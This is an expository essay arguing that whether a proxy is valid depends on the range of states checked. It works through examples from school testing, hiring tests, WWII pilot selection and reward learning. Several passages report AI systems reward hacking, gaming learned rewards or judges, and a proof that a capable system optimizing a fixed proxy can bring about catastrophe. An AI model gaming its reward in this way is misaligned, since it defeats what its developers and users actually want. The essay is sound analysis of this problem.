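# Proxy validity as relative to the range of states checked

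## Proxies, goals and the two ways a proxy is said to fail

A proxy is a measurable quantity that people use in place of something they care about but cannot easily measure. The philosopher Sven Neth gives familiar examples in *Against Proxy Optimization*: test scores for education, step counts for health, GDP for welfare, and citation counts for good research. Proxies make decisions possible when the real goal is too complicated to write down or too slow to observe. When a proxy fails, people usually say either that it worked until somebody started to optimize for it or that it never measured the right thing.

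The choice of explanation affects which remedy people prefer. Someone who believes that pressure ruined a good measure will want to ease the pressure or hide the measure from the people it is used to judge, while someone who believes the measure was wrong from the start will want a different one.

### Test scores as a stand-in for learning

Suppose an education ministry wants to know how much pupils learn at each of its schools. Learning is the goal, $V$. The ministry cannot observe it directly, so it uses each school's average score on a standardized test as the proxy, $U$. A state $s$ is a full description of one possible situation, here one school in one year. It includes who the pupils are, what they knew in September, what the teachers taught, how many hours were spent on old exam papers, and how well the pupils slept before the test. Every state has a value $V(s)$ and a value $U(s)$,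 and the ministry observes only $U(s)$.

Neth distinguishes three ways a proxy's definition can fall short of its goal. It may cover only some of the things that matter, like a test of reading and arithmetic in a school that also teaches history. It may cover all of them but weigh them wrongly, like a simple total of marks across subjects of unequal importance. Or it may be something else that happens to correlate with the goal, as attendance might with learning.

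A distribution records how often each state occurs. The starting distribution describes the ministry's schools before it uses the scores. The ministry might then send extra money to the top tenth of schools, or pay teachers a bonus when scores rise. Either way, the states that now matter have higher scores than the ones it started from. Optimization pressure is how far selecting or acting on the proxy has moved the distribution towards high proxy values.

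Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, formalize the simplest case of this. They write the goal $V$ as $G(s)$ and the metric $U$ as $M(s)$, both functions from states to real numbers. A "regulator" who cannot act on $G$ picks a threshold $c$ and permits only the states where $M(s) \geq c$. Raising $c$ raises the pressure. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) formalizes the same idea by keeping only the top fraction $\alpha$ of cases by the metric and tracking the average value of the goal among them as $\alpha$ shrinks towards zero.

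Choosing schools by score does not change the schools, but a bonus tied to scores changes what they do and can produce states that rarely occurred before.

### Two accounts of the same scores

Suppose test scores used to tell the ministry a good deal about learning. After it introduces the bonus, teachers drill their classes on likely questions, and scores rise but learning does not. The proxy worked until the ministry began rewarding it. *Better Tests Don't Guarantee Better Instruction*, published by ASCD, an American association of educators, offers some evidence that this happens. If rising scores on a high-stakes test reflected learning, the same pupils should also improve on other tests, and they generally do not appear to. The article's example is Brian Jacob's 2002 study of Chicago's public schools, where mathematics achievement rose by 0.30 standard deviations, or 12 percentile points,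 between 1993 and 2000. The evidence is indirect, because a low-stakes test is also a proxy and may cover different material, but this is the kind of divergence we would expect if bonuses raised scores without improving learning.

Proxies also fail this way outside schools. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* treats cases from government, evolution and artificial intelligence as a single phenomenon, in which optimizing an imperfect proxy creates a pressure that drives it away from the goal. In AI, the proxy is often a reward that developers build from human ratings or automatic checks and then train a model to maximize. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a high reward goes with real quality early in training, but later the model reaches unfamiliar kinds of output, where the score depends mostly on superficial features. In *Consequentialist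 Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) assume that human preferences are too complex to codify, so developers have to use a proxy. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable system that optimizes a fixed proxy for outcomes will bring about a catastrophe, while the same proxy yields valuable results if the system's capabilities are limited to the right degree.

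In the other account, a proxy fails without any pressure on it. W. James Popham made this argument about American achievement tests in *Why Standardized Tests Don't Measure Educational Quality* (ASCD, 1999), where he gave three reasons why judging schools by such tests is like "measuring temperature with a tablespoon".

One problem is that the tests do not match the teaching. A 1983 study at Michigan State University compared five standardized mathematics tests with four widely used textbooks for grades 4 to 6, and found that the textbooks did not suitably address between 50 and 80 percent of what the tests measured. Another problem is how test makers choose their questions. They want to spread pupils out along a scale, so they prefer questions that about half of pupils get right and usually drop those that 80 percent or more get right. But pupils tend to do well on the material that teachers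 stress because it is important, so the better a topic is taught, the more likely test makers are to drop questions about it.

The reason Popham found most compelling is that schools control only one of the three causes of pupils' scores. Pupils answer correctly because of what the school taught, the abilities they were born with, or what they picked up at home. One science question for sixth-graders explains that a fruit always contains seeds, then asks which of these is not a fruit: orange, pumpkin, apple or celery. A child whose family never bought celery is at a disadvantage, however good the science lessons are.

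None of this involves cheating or drilling. Popham praised the tests for doing what they were designed to do, which is to compare one pupil's knowledge with that of pupils across the country. The mistake is using them to judge schools. This is a construct error, which means using a proxy that measures something other than the goal, even in ordinary states. In testing, a construct is what a test is supposed to measure. Popham's argument doesn't show that scores carry no information about schools. Teaching is one of the three causes, so some relationship probably remains, though the other two obscure it.

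People who work on metrics often consider both kinds of failure. In *Building less-flawed metrics*, Manheim (2023) includes in one list of failures a measure that aligns badly with the true goal and a "formerly useful measure" that no longer has any validity for it. Manheim also separates the task of specifying a metric that corresponds to the goal from that of stopping people from corrupting the metric.

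### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

Goodhart's law describes a proxy that works until someone optimizes for it. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in 1975. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In a 2017 post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, Scott Garrabrant argued that the law covers several different mechanisms and described four, which his paper with Manheim develops.

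Regressional failure comes from noise. If $M = G + \text{noise}$, the schools with the highest scores got them partly through good teaching and partly through luck, so selecting for high $M$ selects for both. This failure happens whenever the proxy and the goal are not exactly the same.

Extremal failure occurs when selection reaches states unlike those in which the relationship between proxy and goal was observed. Taller people tend to be better at basketball, but the tallest man on record, Robert Wadlow, stood 8 feet 11 inches because of a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk. Manheim and Garrabrant divide extremal failure into two types, depending on whether the regulator's model was too simple or the world itself works differently in the new states.

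Causal failure requires an intervention. A teacher who alters the marks raises $M$ without raising $G$. A teacher who trains pupils in general exam technique raises their scores on two different tests and probably weakens the correlation between those scores. Garrabrant identifies a causal failure by the fact that it disappears when one selects a state with a high proxy value instead of making the value high.

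In adversarial failure, other agents with their own goals learn which metric the regulator uses and arrange things so that high values of it serve those goals. If a teacher alters marks, the failure is causal when the teacher is the regulator and adversarial when the teacher is working to a target set by someone else.

These kinds often occur together, and they differ a lot in how much harm they do. Garrabrant calls the regressional kind "by far the most benign", since the option with the highest proxy value is still the best bet. A little algebra shows why. Suppose that the goal and the noise are independent and normally distributed, with variances $\sigma_G^2$ and $\sigma_X^2$, and that the noise averages zero. Then, for a school with score $m$ when the overall mean is $\mu$,

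$$E[G \mid M = m] - \mu = k\,(m - \mu), \qquad k = \frac{\sigma_G^2}{\sigma_G^2 + \sigma_X^2}.$$

If the two variances are equal, $k$ is one half, and a school that scores 20 points above the mean is on average 10 points above the mean in learning. The ministry gets less learning than the scores suggest, but a higher score still means more learning on average, at every point on the scale. This result depends on the distribution of the error. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies the same model with other distributions and finds that if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the metric and the goal are negatively correlated among the highest values of the metric.

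Extremal failure can occur even when the proxy tracks the goal well at ordinary values. Garrabrant's example is a cloud of points in which proxy and goal are correlated, but no point can lie outside a large circle. If we draw a few points and keep the one with the highest proxy value, its goal value tends to be high as well. Drawing more points improves both for a while, but with enough draws the selected point lies at the edge of the circle, where the proxy is as large as it can be and the goal is back near zero. So few points lie there that they barely affect the overall correlation, and the proxy would have looked good to anyone who checked an ordinary sample.

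### A collapse needs something to collapse

Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as optimization causing a "collapse of the statistical relationship" between the goal and the proxy, so the relationship must have existed beforehand. Garrabrant's post includes the same condition by defining a proxy as a measure that someone "observed to correlate" with the goal, and the word "ceases" implies it in the popular version of the law. On these definitions, Goodhart's law doesn't cover a proxy that never tracked the goal, such as a tablespoon used as a thermometer, however hard anyone optimizes it.

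Garrabrant wrote that there are "(at least) four" mechanisms, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) repeats the qualification, so there is room to propose a fifth. But Garrabrant was counting the ways proxies break when people optimize for them, and a fifth mechanism of that kind would not obviously cover a proxy that was useless from the start.

The boundary is also less sharp than the definition suggests. Manheim and Garrabrant consider a metric with several causes besides the goal, and they treat these as noise that makes regressional failure worse. Popham's complaint about ability and home background fits that description quite well, at least if these vary independently of the teaching. In the formula above they increase $\sigma_X^2$ and so reduce $k$. When $k$ is one half, the scores are a decent guide to learning, but when it is one fiftieth they are close to worthless, and most people would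 say that the test measures something else. Both cases still count as weak relationships that selection can weaken further, and only a metric with no relationship to the goal falls strictly outside the definition.

How people describe a proxy's failure can also depend on when they check it. Suppose two inspectors examine the same test. The first compares scores with learning before the ministry introduces its bonus, finds that they agree, and later sees the agreement disappear. This inspector reports that the test worked until schools started teaching to it. The second arrives after the bonus, samples schools that already drill their pupils, and finds no agreement. This inspector reports that the test never measured learning. Each report is accurate about the schools its author visited. Are these two failures, or one failure described by two people who checked different states?

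## What it means for a proxy to be valid over a set of states

Neither inspector could compare scores with learning in every possible school, so each drew schools from some distribution $D$ and reached a verdict about that distribution. $D$ might describe a country's schools in an ordinary year, the same schools after a bonus or, for an AI system, the situations that its current behavior brings about. So "the test is valid" is incomplete until someone specifies $D$. Testing specialists disagree about whether validity belongs to a test or to an interpretation of its scores, but either way, people who call a proxy valid may mean at least four different things.

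### Four definitions

The most common definition uses correlation. The correlation between proxy and goal over $D$ is

$$\rho_D(U,V) = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_D(U,V)}{\sigma_D(U)\,\sigma_D(V)},$$

where the covariance on top is positive if $U$ and $V$ tend to be high together, and each $\sigma$ is a standard deviation, a measure of spread. The result lies between $-1$ and $1$, and the proxy counts as valid over $D$ if it exceeds some agreed positive level. Carretta and Ree (2000), in *Pilot Selection Methods*, describe correlation as the usual index of how well a test predicts performance.

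Someone who buys a thermometer wants bounded error instead, meaning that the reading is never far from the truth. For some tolerance $\varepsilon$,

$$|U(s) - V(s)| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every state } s \text{ that } D \text{ can produce.}$$

This only makes sense if proxy and goal share a unit.

Someone compiling a league table needs only the right order. Pair ordering holds over $D$ if, for every two states $s$ and $t$ that $D$ can produce, $U(s) > U(t)$ implies $V(s) > V(t)$. A looser version measures the share of pairs that the proxy puts in the right order.

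Finally, a ministry that picks schools by score may care only whether picking them this way beats picking at random. Selection on the proxy raises the average goal at a cutoff $c$ if

$$E_D[V \mid U \ge c] > E_D[V].$$

The cutoff is the one in Manheim and Garrabrant's model of selection. Carretta and Ree define predictive validity in nearly the same way, as how much the people a selection method accepts would differ in performance from those it rejects if the organization had taken all of them.

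A proxy can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose a clerk adds 100 points to every school's score by mistake. The correlation and order are unchanged and selection works as well as before, but every score is wrong by 100. Now suppose three schools have learning levels of 70, 71 and 72 and scores of 72, 71 and 70. No score is off by more than 2, but the correlation is $-1$, every pair is in the wrong order, and the school with the highest score is the worst. A proxy with error at most $\varepsilon$ can only reverse pairs whose goal values differ by $2\varepsilon$ or less, so an error of 2 points does little harm among schools that differ by 30 but can ruin the ranking of schools that hardly differ.

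A high correlation doesn't guarantee that selecting by the proxy works. Imagine 100 schools with scores from 1 to 100. In the first 99, learning equals the score. The hundredth has the top score because it cheated, and its pupils learned nothing. The correlation between score and learning is still 0.94, and 98 percent of pairs are in the right order. If a ministry picks the top ten schools, their average learning is 85.5, against 49.5 for all schools. If it picks only the top one, that school's learning is zero. If the top school had instead done serious harm, giving it a value of $-2{,}000$, the correlation would be slightly below zero, with 98 percent of pairs still in the right order.

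There is an exact connection between correlation and selection. The covariance adds up the gains from selection over all possible cutoffs:

$$\mathrm{Cov}_D(U,V) = \int P_D(U \ge c)\,\big(E_D[V \mid U \ge c] - E_D[V]\big)\,dc.$$

Each cutoff counts in proportion to the share of states that pass it, so a positive correlation means that selection helps on balance. The very strict cutoffs that matter to someone who optimizes hard contribute almost nothing to the sum, because almost no state passes them.

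The definitions also behave differently when the set of states shrinks. If bounded error or perfect ordering holds throughout a set, it holds in every subset. Correlation and the gain from selection may not carry over to a subset, because they summarize a whole distribution. They can change when some states become more common and others rarer, even if $U(s)$ and $V(s)$ stay the same in every state.

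### Checked range, range of agreement and range of use

Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind instruments that read too low once the wind exceeds their design limits. Suppose an airport gauge reads correctly in winds up to 100 kilometres per hour but too low in stronger winds. The engineer who installed it tested it in winds up to 60. One night a storm reaches 120, and the control tower relies on the gauge.

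The checked range, the states from which the validation sample came, runs from 0 to 60. It depends on the engineer, who could have extended it by waiting for a windier day, without altering the gauge. The range of agreement, where proxy and goal agree, runs from 0 to 100 regardless of what anyone tests. The range of use covers the states that arise once people rely on the proxy. Here it runs up to 120, and it depends on the weather and on what the tower does with the readings.

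"The gauge is valid" could refer to any of these. At 80 kilometres per hour the gauge gives a correct reading, though no test supports it. At 120 the reading is wrong, and trusting it is a range error, which means relying on a proxy in states outside its range of agreement. People in the tower can't tell the two situations apart, because the engineer tested neither speed.

Whether a proxy has a definite range of agreement depends on how agreement is defined. If it means bounded error, each state either meets the bound or doesn't, so the range is a definite set. If it means matching the goal's ordering, agreement is a relation between states and can't be checked one state at a time. When a proxy puts two schools in the wrong order, removing either one restores agreement, and there is no fact about which of them was outside the range. If agreement is defined by correlation or selection, it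 also depends on how often each state occurs. With these definitions, it is more accurate to ask over which distributions a proxy agrees with its goal than to look for a boundary between good and bad states.

### How selection shrinks a correlation

Employers often use a hiring test on a wider range of people than they can check it on. They give it to everyone who applies, but they can compare scores with job performance only among the people they hired. If they hired people with high scores, the scores in their sample are bunched together, which lowers the correlation between scores and performance. Psychologists call this problem range restriction.

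To see how it works, measure both the test score $U$ and performance $V$ in units that give each a standard deviation of 1 among all applicants, and set both averages to zero. Suppose that

$$V = rU + e,$$

where $r$ is the correlation among all applicants and $e$ is the part of performance that the test doesn't predict. The variance of $e$ is then $1 - r^2$, and we assume it is the same at every score. Now the employer hires by score, and the standard deviation of $U$ falls from 1 to $k$. The predictable part of performance, $rU$, now has a standard deviation of $rk$. The unpredictable part varies as much as before, so the total variance of performance is $r^2k^2 + 1 - r^2$. The new correlation is the spread of the predictable part divided by the spread of the whole:

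$$r' = \frac{rk}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2k^2}}.$$

With $r = 0.6$ and $k = 0.5$, the numerator is 0.3 and the denominator is $\sqrt{0.64 + 0.09} \approx 0.854$, so $r' \approx 0.35$.

Test scores differ less among the people hired, so they account for a smaller share of the differences in performance. An extra point on the test still goes with the same average gain in performance, and the test's errors are still the same size.

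Dunbar and Linn (1991), in *Range Restriction Adjustments in the Prediction of Military Job Performance*, illustrated this with 5,000 artificial cases in which test and performance correlate at 0.60. When they kept only the half with the higher test scores, the correlation fell to 0.398, close to the 0.41 that the formula gives for that much selection. They also worked out what happens when an organization selects people with one test and then compares that test with one it didn't use. In their example, the tests correlate with performance at 0.50 and 0.45 among all applicants, and with each other at 0.50.

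| Share of applicants kept | Spread of the selection test | Correlation of the selection test with performance | Correlation of the other test with performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.000 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 70% | 0.701 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| 50% | 0.603 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| 30% | 0.515 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| 5% | 0.371 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

Once the organization rejects about 40 percent of applicants or more, the better test looks like the worse one, because its correlation falls more when the organization selects on it directly. A manager who trusted these correlations might replace the better test with an inferior one. The case for replacing it would appear stronger the more heavily the organization had relied on it.

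### The cadets who entered training whatever their scores

The US Army Air Forces had a severe version of this problem during the Second World War. From January 1942 they screened applicants for flight crews with a qualifying examination, which between 25 and 50 percent failed, depending on the period. Those who passed took a battery of further tests. Psychologists combined the results into a "stanine" for each job, a score from 1 to 9, and from December 1942 men with low stanines could not enter training. By the end of 1944 the stanine requirement was excluding about 70 percent of the new trainees who reached that stage. None of the rejected men had flown, so nobody could say how they would have done.

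Statisticians already had formulas for estimating the answer, but DuBois (1947), in *The Classification Program*, gives several reasons why the psychologists wanted to observe it directly. Real results would persuade laymen better than calculations would. The formulas also relied on assumptions that needed testing, and they didn't fully cover cases where men had passed several hurdles in turn.

In 1943 the Air Forces waived all mental requirements for one group of volunteers. Recruiters took men aged 18 to 27 who passed the physical examination, regardless of their scores on the qualifying examination, and sent them to pilot training alongside ordinary cadets. The men took the usual tests, but their stanines stayed out of their service records so the training schools could not see them. Staff outside the project were to be told about it only if their duties required it.

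The group had 1,311 men, and 41.9 percent of those with recorded scores had failed the qualifying examination. Only about 20 percent of the group graduated from pilot training. Of 150 men with a pilot stanine of 1, none graduated, and of 291 men with a stanine of 2 or 3, only 16 did. Of 98 men with a stanine of 8 or 9, which for some included a bonus for flying experience, only 15 dropped out because of poor flying or fear, or at their own request.

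In *Problems and Techniques*, Thorndike (1947) calculated how well each test predicted success in training, first for 1,036 men in the group and then for the 136 of them who met the standards in force at the end of the war. A man met those standards if he passed the qualifying examination and reached a pilot stanine of 7.

| Test | Correlation with success, all 1,036 men | Correlation with success, 136 qualified men |
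|---|---|---|
| Pilot stanine | 0.64 | 0.18 |
| General Information | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| Instrument Comprehension | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Mechanical Principles | 0.44 | 0.03 |
| Complex Coordination | 0.40 | −0.03 |
| Arithmetic Reasoning | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Finger Dexterity | 0.18 | 0.00 |

Among all the men, the stanine was by far the best predictor in the table and the coordination test was a good one, but someone who saw only the qualified men would have concluded that the stanine was a weak predictor and the coordination test useless.

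Thorndike warned that the exact numbers for the qualified men deserve little weight because there were so few of these men. If stanines of 7, 8 and 9 occurred among them in their usual proportions, the spread of their stanines would be about 0.38 of the full spread, and by the formula, range restriction would lower a correlation of 0.64 to about 0.30. The observed correlation was 0.18, but with only 136 men, the difference could easily be due to chance. The formula also isn't strictly suited to a pass-or-fail outcome. Range restriction therefore probably accounts for most of the drop, though the experiment is not a precise test of the formula.

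In a milder comparison in DuBois, limited to men who had passed the qualifying examination, the correlation between the Army's General Classification Test and success also fell, from 0.31 to 0.17. The correlation for a test of rudder control, which had little in common with the examination, stayed at 0.40. In general, the more closely a test's scores followed those on the examination, the more its correlation with success fell.

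### Which figure is the right one?

An air force deciding whom to train needs the test's correlation for everyone it might train. Thorndike argued for correcting correlations from the men already in training because the Air Forces were going to apply the test weights to everyone who took the tests. An instructor ranking cadets already on the course has more use for the lower, uncorrected correlation. The psychologist Cyril Burt described a "time-honoured fallacy" of judging a selection examination by how well it ranks the people it selected, and *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* says researchers still commit it.

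Some researchers object to the corrections. Carretta and Ree discuss Damos's 1996 argument that the uncorrected correlation is the most accurate one because airlines never test a completely unscreened population. They cite the cadets in reply. But Damos has a point about the comparison group, which should be the group somebody wants to draw a conclusion about. Carretta and Ree partly accommodate this point in *Correction for Range Restriction* (2021). They write that a law school that wants to know how well an admissions test works should correct to the spread of scores among its own applicants, because correcting to the national spread would probably overstate the test's validity.

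That group can be hard to define, because people who apply for a job have already selected themselves by experience, confidence and other factors, as *Does IQ Really Predict Job Performance?* points out. Psychologists also disagree about how much range restriction there usually is. *Correcting for range restriction in meta-analysis* (2023) defends the view that it is small in many settings, so omitting the correction makes only a modest difference. If so, the cadets are an extreme case. They show how far the figure can move, but most employers reject a much smaller share of applicants than the 87 percent excluded here.

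Correcting a correlation also requires assumptions about states that nobody checked. The calculation extends the line found among the people hired to the people rejected, and assumes that performance keeps rising with the score at the same rate and scatters around the line by the same amount. The extended line would be wrong if there were a threshold score below which nobody could learn to fly. The Air Forces avoided these assumptions by training the men they would have rejected, which widened the checked range.

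### When selection makes a proxy valid

Selection can also raise a correlation. If scores are normally distributed and a researcher compares only the top and bottom fifths of scorers, the spread of scores grows to about 1.48 times its original size. By the same formula, a correlation of 0.60 then rises to 0.74. Carretta and Ree call this range enhancement.

When people select on something other than the proxy alone, even the sign of a correlation can change. Sackett, Lievens and colleagues (2007), in *A cautionary note on the effects of range restriction on predictor intercorrelations*, simulated applicants who took two tests and kept the half with the higher total. A correlation of 0.50 between the tests fell to 0.05, and a correlation of zero became $-0.47$. An applicant who did badly on one test could get in only by doing very well on the other, so among those admitted, a low score on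 one tended to go with a high score on the other. The effect was similar among 1,787 medical and dental students in Belgium, whose admission had depended partly on a science test and a test of general cognitive ability. The two tests correlated at 0.13 among the students, but at an estimated 0.46 among all applicants.

Manheim and Garrabrant describe a metric that is uncorrelated with a goal over all states but positively correlated with it over the states that somebody selects. For example, suppose a factory wires half its gauges backwards, so that they show $-10$ when the true value is 10. Across the whole batch, readings are uncorrelated with true values. But if a buyer happens to choose gauges by some feature that only the correctly wired ones have, every reading the buyer sees will match the true value, even though no gauge has changed.

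In their model the metric is $M = G \times X$, where $G$ is the goal and $X$ is some other quantity, which plays the part of the wiring. If $G$ and $X$ are independent,

$$\mathrm{Cov}(G, M) = E[G^2X] - E[G]\,E[GX] = E[X]\,\mathrm{Var}(G).$$

The covariance is zero only if $X$ has mean zero or $G$ never varies. Manheim and Garrabrant let $X$ be normal with any mean, but their result holds only if the mean is zero, because otherwise the metric already correlates with the goal before selection.

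Suppose a regulator whose goal $G_R$ differs from the agent's goal $G$ uses the metric $M_R = G_R + X$ and keeps only the states where $M_R$ is high. Those states tend to have high values of $X$. If $G$ is independent of both $G_R$ and $X$, this selection does not change the distribution of $G$ but raises the average of $X$ above zero, so $M$ now correlates positively with $G$. An agent who knows what the regulator will do can therefore choose $M$ in advance. Manheim and Garrabrant present this as a way for the agent to hijack the regulator's selection.

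If $G$, $G_R$ and $X$ all follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the correlation between $M$ and $G$ rises from zero over all states to 0.56 when the regulator keeps the top half of states, and to 0.89 when it keeps the top 5 percent. Someone who had checked $M$ against $G$ over all states would have rejected $M$ as a proxy.

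## The argument that the two failures are one

In Manheim and Garrabrant's hijacking example, the regulator's selection changes only the set of states, not the metric or the agent's goal, yet this is enough to turn a useless proxy into a good one. The range thesis applies the same reasoning to the two inspectors who disagreed about the ministry's test. According to the thesis, a proxy is valid only relative to a distribution, so "it worked until we optimized it" and "it never worked" may describe the same mismatch between proxy and goal.

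The argument has no single author, but each of its four premises has defenders:

1. The proxy and the goal are fixed functions of the state.
2. Every check samples states from some distribution.
3. To claim that a proxy is valid is to claim that it agrees with the goal over some distribution.
4. Optimization changes how often each state occurs but leaves the two functions alone.

Both inspectors are describing the same two functions (premises 1 and 4), and each report is about the schools its author sampled (premises 2 and 3). If scores and learning agree in some schools and disagree in others, the reports can differ only because the inspectors stopped sampling at different points.

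Premises 1 and 4 are a common way to set up the mathematics of optimization. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart’s law* defines a true objective and a proxy objective on a set of possible outcomes, such as all pairs of a question and an answer. Optimizing the proxy changes the probability distribution over these outcomes but not the objectives. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* likewise writes the gap between true reward and proxy reward as a function of the prompt and the output, and describes reward hacking as a shift of probability towards outputs that raise the proxy and lower the true reward. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) applies the idea to reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. A reward model learns from an early version of the language model's answers, but then has to score answers from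 later versions, which differ more and more from the ones it learned from.

Premise 2 is the least controversial. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that a static benchmark is a fixed sample from a fixed distribution, so a high score cannot show how well a model will do once the distribution shifts. *Take Goodhart Seriously* similarly argues that a finite set of training examples specifies an objective on only part of the space of possible inputs.

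*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) is the clearest source for premise 3. It defines a proxy reward as one that correlates with the true reward over the states and actions that some "base policy" visits, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions. For example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for traffic flow when people drive as usual. The definition allows the two rewards to differ by any amount in situations the base policy rarely or never reaches.

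Demanding agreement everywhere would rule out nearly every proxy. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy "unhackable" if raising its expected total can never lower the expected total of the true reward. They proved that if an agent can follow any policy, including policies that choose at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it is a rescaled copy of the true reward or one of the two rewards is constant. The expected total is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each state. If the two rewards weight these frequencies differently, some change in the frequencies will raise one sum and lower the other.

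### Three checkers and one pair of functions

A small example shows how much a verdict can depend on the sample. Let the state be a whole number $x$ from 0 to 10, and let

$$U(x) = x, \qquad V(x) = \begin{cases} x & \text{if } x \le 6,\\ 12 - x & \text{if } x > 6. \end{cases}$$

$x$ could be the hours a class spends each week on practice questions. The test score $U$ keeps rising with practice. Learning, $V$, rises until practice reaches 6 hours and then falls as further practice crowds out lessons. Three people check the score against learning, each in a different set of classes.

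| Hours of practice in the sample | Correlation of score and learning | Largest error | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | +1 | 0 | 15 of 15 |
| 7 to 10 | −1 | 8 | 0 of 6 |
| 0 to 10 | +0.49 | 8 | 35 of 55 |

Suppose classes normally practice for 0 to 5 hours and a bonus pushes them to 7 or more. Three checkers will then disagree about the score, even though all of them did their arithmetic correctly. The one who sampled 0 to 5 hours will say the score worked until the ministry rewarded it. The one who sampled 7 to 10 will say it never measured learning and even ranks classes backwards. The one who sampled the whole range will call it a fair but imperfect measure.

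The checker who sampled 7 to 10 might propose replacing the score with $12 - U$, which matches learning exactly in that sample. But if the ministry then cancels the bonus and classes return to 5 hours or less, the new measure will rank every pair of classes in the wrong order.

Even the checker who sampled every state could be surprised by the effect of selecting for high scores. If all eleven states are equally common, average learning is 3.18. Keeping only classes with a score of at least 5 raises the average to 4.17, but a cutoff of 7 gives 3.5, and a cutoff of 8 gives 3.0, which is worse than not selecting. OpenAI measures the amount of optimization by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. For a simple cutoff, it equals minus the logarithm of the share of states that pass. Three of eleven states pass a cutoff of 8, so the divergence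 is $-\ln(3/11) \approx 1.3$. This is mild selection, slightly weaker than keeping only the top quarter of states.

If the starting distribution contains no classes with more than 5 hours of practice, selecting among existing classes can't produce one, however strict the cutoff. Any distribution that included such classes would have infinite divergence from the starting one. So if the score worked until the bonus arrived, either classes with heavy practice already existed and the sample missed them, or the bonus created them.

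Situations that distinguish a proxy from the goal are easy to miss when they are rare. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies agents that train mostly in situations where pursuing the proxy looks the same as pursuing the goal. The distinguishing situations make up a share $\alpha$ of training and a larger share $\beta$ of deployment, and the worrying case is an $\alpha$ near zero with a $\beta$ near one. If $\alpha$ is one in a thousand, a random sample of a thousand training situations has a 37 percent chance of containing no distinguishing ones.

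In language model training, how good a proxy looks can also depend on when someone checks it. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) followed a small language model as it trained against a specially trained AI judge that reasons before giving its verdict. Between steps 320 and 460, the model's rating from that judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while its rating from a separate reference judge fell from 803 to 502. A second model, trained against an off-the-shelf judge, had a reference rating of 542 at step 460, its highest in the run. By the reference rating, the specially trained judge was therefore the better choice at step 320 but the worse one at step 460. The reference rating is itself a proxy for what people want, so these figures don't establish that the answers got worse for human readers.

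The example of the three checkers shows that the two reports can describe one failure, but they don't have to. If learning were $10 - x$ instead, the score would rank classes backwards in every possible sample, and nobody could truthfully say that it used to work.

### What the extremal category already concedes

The usual classification of Goodhart failures includes much of this argument. In Manheim and Garrabrant's account, both subtypes of extremal failure depend on which region someone observed.

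One of the two failures is model insufficiency. Somebody learns a relationship that is roughly accurate in the initial region, and selection then moves to a region where it isn't. A common cause is fitting a simple curve because the more complicated terms are too small to notice in the initial region. Suppose the score $x$ is hours of practice, and learning is $x - x^2/10$. In classes with 0, 1 and 2 hours of practice, learning is 0, 0.9 and 1.6, and its correlation with the score is 0.997. Learning peaks at 5 hours and falls back to zero at 10. Someone who samples classes with 8, 9 and 10 hours will find a correlation of −0.997, although the same formula applies to every class.

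The other subtype is a change in regime, where the relationship itself is different beyond some point. Manheim and Garrabrant's simple model is

$$G = \begin{cases} M + b & \text{if } M \le a,\\ M + c & \text{if } M > a, \end{cases}$$

with different errors $b$ and $c$ on the two sides of $a$. They give the example of wind speed and height, whose relationship changes above the lowest layer of the atmosphere. The classes in the table also go through a change in regime, at 6 hours.

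A careful checker is more likely to foresee model insufficiency than a change in regime. In the example with the curve, a straight line through the first two points predicts learning of 1.8 at 2 hours, but the true value is 1.6, so precise measurements inside the sample already suggest that the relationship isn't linear. There may be no such evidence before a change in regime. A checker could know everything about classes with 0 to 5 hours of practice and still have no reason to expect a reversal at 6.

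Both definitions mention an observed region, so how a failure is classified depends partly on the observer. Someone whose first sample comes from classes with 7 to 10 hours never sees a positive relationship for optimization to destroy, so the same score and goal are no longer an example of extremal failure. Garrabrant's remedy in *Goodhart Taxonomy* also refers to a range. He recommends choosing an option with a high proxy value, but not so high that it leads to a domain very different from the one in which the proxy was learned.

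The other kinds of Goodhart failure give the argument less support. The noise behind regressional failure is present in ordinary states, where a large enough check will reveal it. Causal and adversarial failures happen because somebody acts, and it is less obvious that acting on a proxy only changes which states are common.

### Rewards that could train one agent but not another

Experiments with learned rewards come close to testing the argument directly. In reinforcement learning, an agent receives a numerical reward for what it does, and training makes well-rewarded behavior more common. Developers who can't write down a suitable reward can have a model learn one from people's choices between pairs of short clips of behavior. The agent usually trains at the same time and supplies the clips. Even if the agent ends up doing the task well, the learned reward may not capture the task.

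In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) checked whether this conclusion holds. They trained one agent, the sampler, alongside the learned reward, then froze the reward and used it to train a new agent, the relearner, from a random start. They simulated the human choices using a true reward they had chosen themselves, so they could score both agents by that reward.

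In one experiment the agent was HalfCheetah, a simulated robot whose true reward depends on its forward speed and effort. Every learned reward came from 2,000 comparisons, but the samplers trained for different numbers of steps, up to 8 million. For each training length, the researchers learned ten rewards and trained five relearners on each. Samplers that trained longer performed better, but the relearners trained on their rewards performed worse.

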